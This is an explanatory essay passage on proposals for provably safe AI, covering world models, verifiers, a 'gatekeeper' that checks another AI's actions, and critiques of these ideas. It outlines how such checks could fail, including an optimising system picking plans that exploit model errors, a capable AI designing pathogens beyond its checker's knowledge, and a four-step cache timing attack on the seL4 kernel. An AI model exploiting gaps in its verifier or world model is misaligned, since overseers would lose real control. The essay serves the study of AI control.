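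Level 1 has the same problem as the vault. A simulator that nobody can read has no variable called "diamond", so a specification would need a reporter to find what represents the diamond. Accurate predictions can also hide a faulty model. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), researchers searched for sequences of chess moves that would make trained networks predict an illegal move. Some of the predicted moves started from an empty square or used the opponent's piece. The researchers could recognise these errors because people wrote the rules of chess.

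The test at level 2 checks that the system gives enough weight to models that scientists have already proposed. It can catch a system that has missed established science, but it is less useful for checking the system's own discoveries.

### Leaving room for ignorance

A world model doesn't need to predict everything. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using nondeterminism to handle people and other systems too complex to predict. The model contains a set of things that might happen instead of one forecast, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them.

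For example, a car approaching a pedestrian at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. The model might assume only that the pedestrian moves at no more than 3 metres per second, in any direction. She could then cover 6 metres while the car brakes, so the car must slow down earlier if she is within 6 metres of the stretch of road it needs for stopping. This rule doesn't require knowing where she wants to go. If engineers allow for a sprinter at 10 metres per second, the distance becomes 20 metres, and the car will have to drive very slowly on any busy street.

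A formal model can bound where a pedestrian might go because a pedestrian's speed has an obvious limit, but there is no obvious limit on what a person might do after talking to a chatbot. If the model allows every possible reaction, almost any sentence could lead to harm, and no useful chatbot could pass verification. If the model excludes unlikely reactions, somebody must know which ones a very persuasive system couldn't bring about.

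Dalrymple and colleagues also want the model to state how likely it is to be wrong. Their simple example covers a period of n steps. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe according to the model, then

P(the system is safe in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, the guarantee is about 37 per cent if ε = 0.001 and about 99.9 per cent if ε = 0.000001. But 1,000 one-second steps last less than 17 minutes, and over a year of such steps even the smaller ε gives a bound too close to zero to be useful. The real probability of avoiding an accident may be much higher than these bounds, because an error in the model need not cause one.

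It is also unclear where a trustworthy value of ε would come from. Testing can show how often the model is wrong in situations that have already come up. But a system that searches millions of plans for the best predicted result will tend to choose plans whose results the model overestimates, including some that look good only because the model is wrong about them, such as the photograph in front of the lens. The relevant error rate is the one for the plans the system picks, which may be far higher than the rate in the tests.

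### A kernel that keeps its promises and leaks

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how a correct proof can miss a known fact about the machine. A kernel controls which programs may use which parts of a computer. In 2009, researchers at the Australian institute NICTA completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code, about 8,700 lines, meets its specification. They later proved that, in a suitable configuration, information can't pass between programs the kernel is supposed to keep apart.

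The model behind these proofs described memory, but not how long each operation takes. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache. Reading from it takes a few ticks of the processor's clock, and reading from main memory can take a few hundred. A spying program can exploit the difference:

1. The spy fills the cache with its own data and waits.
2. The victim program runs and reads one of two areas of memory, depending on a secret bit.
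3. The victim's data pushes some of the spy's data out of the cache.
4. The spy reads its own data again and times each read. The slow ones reveal which area the victim used.

A spy program can learn a secret while accessing only its own memory, without the kernel ever breaking its specification. In 2014 David Cock and three colleagues published 2,000 hours of measurements of such leaks on the seL4 kernel. Some defences that had worked well on older processors were less effective on newer ones. In 2018 seL4's developers had to add their own protection against Meltdown, a newly discovered flaw in many Intel processors that lets a program read the kernel's memory through traces in the cache.

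The proofs are still useful because they rule out a huge number of ordinary attacks. The researchers acknowledged that timing was outside their model, and they could study the gap because they knew how caches work. But a more capable attacker might use a physical effect that no engineer considered when defining the model.

### Can anyone model the dangerous parts?

Andrew Dickson, who published a critique of these proposals in 2024, thinks such gaps will defeat them for the threats that matter most. He draws a comparison with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in its software, but they had no proof about the landing itself. In one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other four-fifths in place.

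Biology is harder still. Dickson thinks the safety proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro want for DNA orders would require predicting what a new virus would do in a human body over several years. A leading cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to know the body's starting state, and Google scientists' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

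Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing program, also objects to the DNA proposal. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that it asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. More generally, he argues that a world model only shifts the difficulty to convincing him that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

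Part of this criticism doesn't apply to what Dalrymple and colleagues propose. They suggest synthesisers that can't make certain known pathogens, which requires a list of sequences and a way to compare them, but no simulated body. However, a list covers only what biologists already know to be dangerous, so it wouldn't stop an AI system from designing something new, which is the case where the system knows more than its checker.

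Software has the same difficulty. One participant in the debate over Dickson's critique imagined a program that sends ordinary requests to a database elsewhere on the internet, where they trigger an undiscovered bug. To prove that a program never does this, someone would need an exact model of every server it might contact, including the unknown bugs.

Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, so they don't have to verify the world as it is. He argued that physicists have a complete formal account of the laws that govern everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has its own experimentally based formal models, which researchers are starting to write in Lean. His main goal is also narrower than Dickson suggests. He wants software, hardware and cryptography that a specified class of attackers provably can't break.

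Critics in the same discussion accepted much of the physics but denied that it lets engineers derive the behaviour of bridges from that of particles. Engineers use one set of approximations for optical fibres and another for friction, and they choose them partly by experiment. One critic said someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would have no idea which kinds of ice form under pressure. If the critics are right, level 4 is out of reach for most of what an AI system might affect, although it could work for a lock or a chip. Omohundro's defence is strongest for things people build from scratch, which excludes the human body.

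### Who could audit the model

Dalrymple and colleagues dispute the claim that the world is too complex to model. Many of the worst scenarios assume an AI system that can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably. Such a system must be able to predict the results of its actions, so if AI becomes that dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

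The argument implies that an accurate model will probably exist somewhere, but it could be inside the dangerous system, in a form that nobody can read. Attackers also need less accuracy than defenders, because an attacker only has to understand one attack that works, while a defender's proof must rule out all of them. And a system can carry out a complicated plan without predicting every step if it can observe the results and adjust.

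At level 3, experts audit the whole model. This is realistic for a warehouse or a power station, where they know everything the model ought to contain. But if a system far better at biology than the experts wrote a model of infection, the model would include mechanisms they had never heard of. They could test its predictions in the laboratory, and a long record of correct predictions would be good evidence for the model. They would still have to choose the experiments, and the one that mattered might be unsafe to run.

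Developers could insist on models that people can read, but those models would be less accurate. One researcher guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a future GPT-10 whose world model people understood as well as their own would be about as useful as GPT-6. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may sometimes be a basic trade-off between how readable a model is and how well it predicts, particularly for human behaviour. A company that accepted lower accuracy would be competing with companies that didn't.

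### A cautious distribution over theories

Yoshua Bengio's proposal tries to make ignorance itself part of the calculation. Instead of one world model, an AI system would estimate how probable each possible theory T is, given the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

P(T) is a theory's probability before the data came in, and the theory becomes more probable if it predicted the data well. Nobody can list every theory, so Bengio would train a neural network to produce theories at random, each with a frequency close to its probability. With more computing power, the network should get closer to the right probabilities, and developers could estimate its remaining error by sampling.

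The system would then judge an action by the worst theory that is still credible, where an ordinary forecast would take an average. Imagine a decision about whether to release a new soil bacterium:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of serious harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The bacterium dies out within weeks | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| It spreads slowly | 0.08 | 1% |
| It displaces bacteria that crops need | 0.02 | 60% |

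The average chance of harm is about 1.4 per cent, so the release would be allowed under a 5 per cent limit. If the system has to account for every theory with a probability of at least 0.01, it must use the third theory's estimate of 60 per cent and refuse. More data might make the third theory unlikely enough for the release to be acceptable.

This is a sensible way to act when nobody knows which theory is right. But it protects people only if the theories the network rates as credible include one that predicts the harm. A long enough list of theories would also include one that predicts disaster for almost any action, so someone must decide how improbable a theory has to be before the system may ignore it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that survive translation into ordinary language and back, so that people can inspect them, but this would put true theories that translate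 poorly at a disadvantage. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to build a system along these lines that explains and predicts but doesn't act.

Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed, is the largest public attempt to combine world models, specifications and verifiers. It is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under ARIA's 2024 plan, mathematicians and computer scientists would create a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. A machine-learning team would train AI systems to write in this language and build a "gatekeeper" that checks what another AI system proposes to do. Other teams would try the result on problems such as running an electricity grid.

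In late 2025, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly, ARIA reportedly shifted its effort towards the mathematical tools and dropped the second phase of the machine-learning part, which would have paid a single organisation to build the specialised systems. If general-purpose models can write the world models, the tools' users will need to be able to tell whether a description of a power grid leaves out faults that spread from a neighbouring country.
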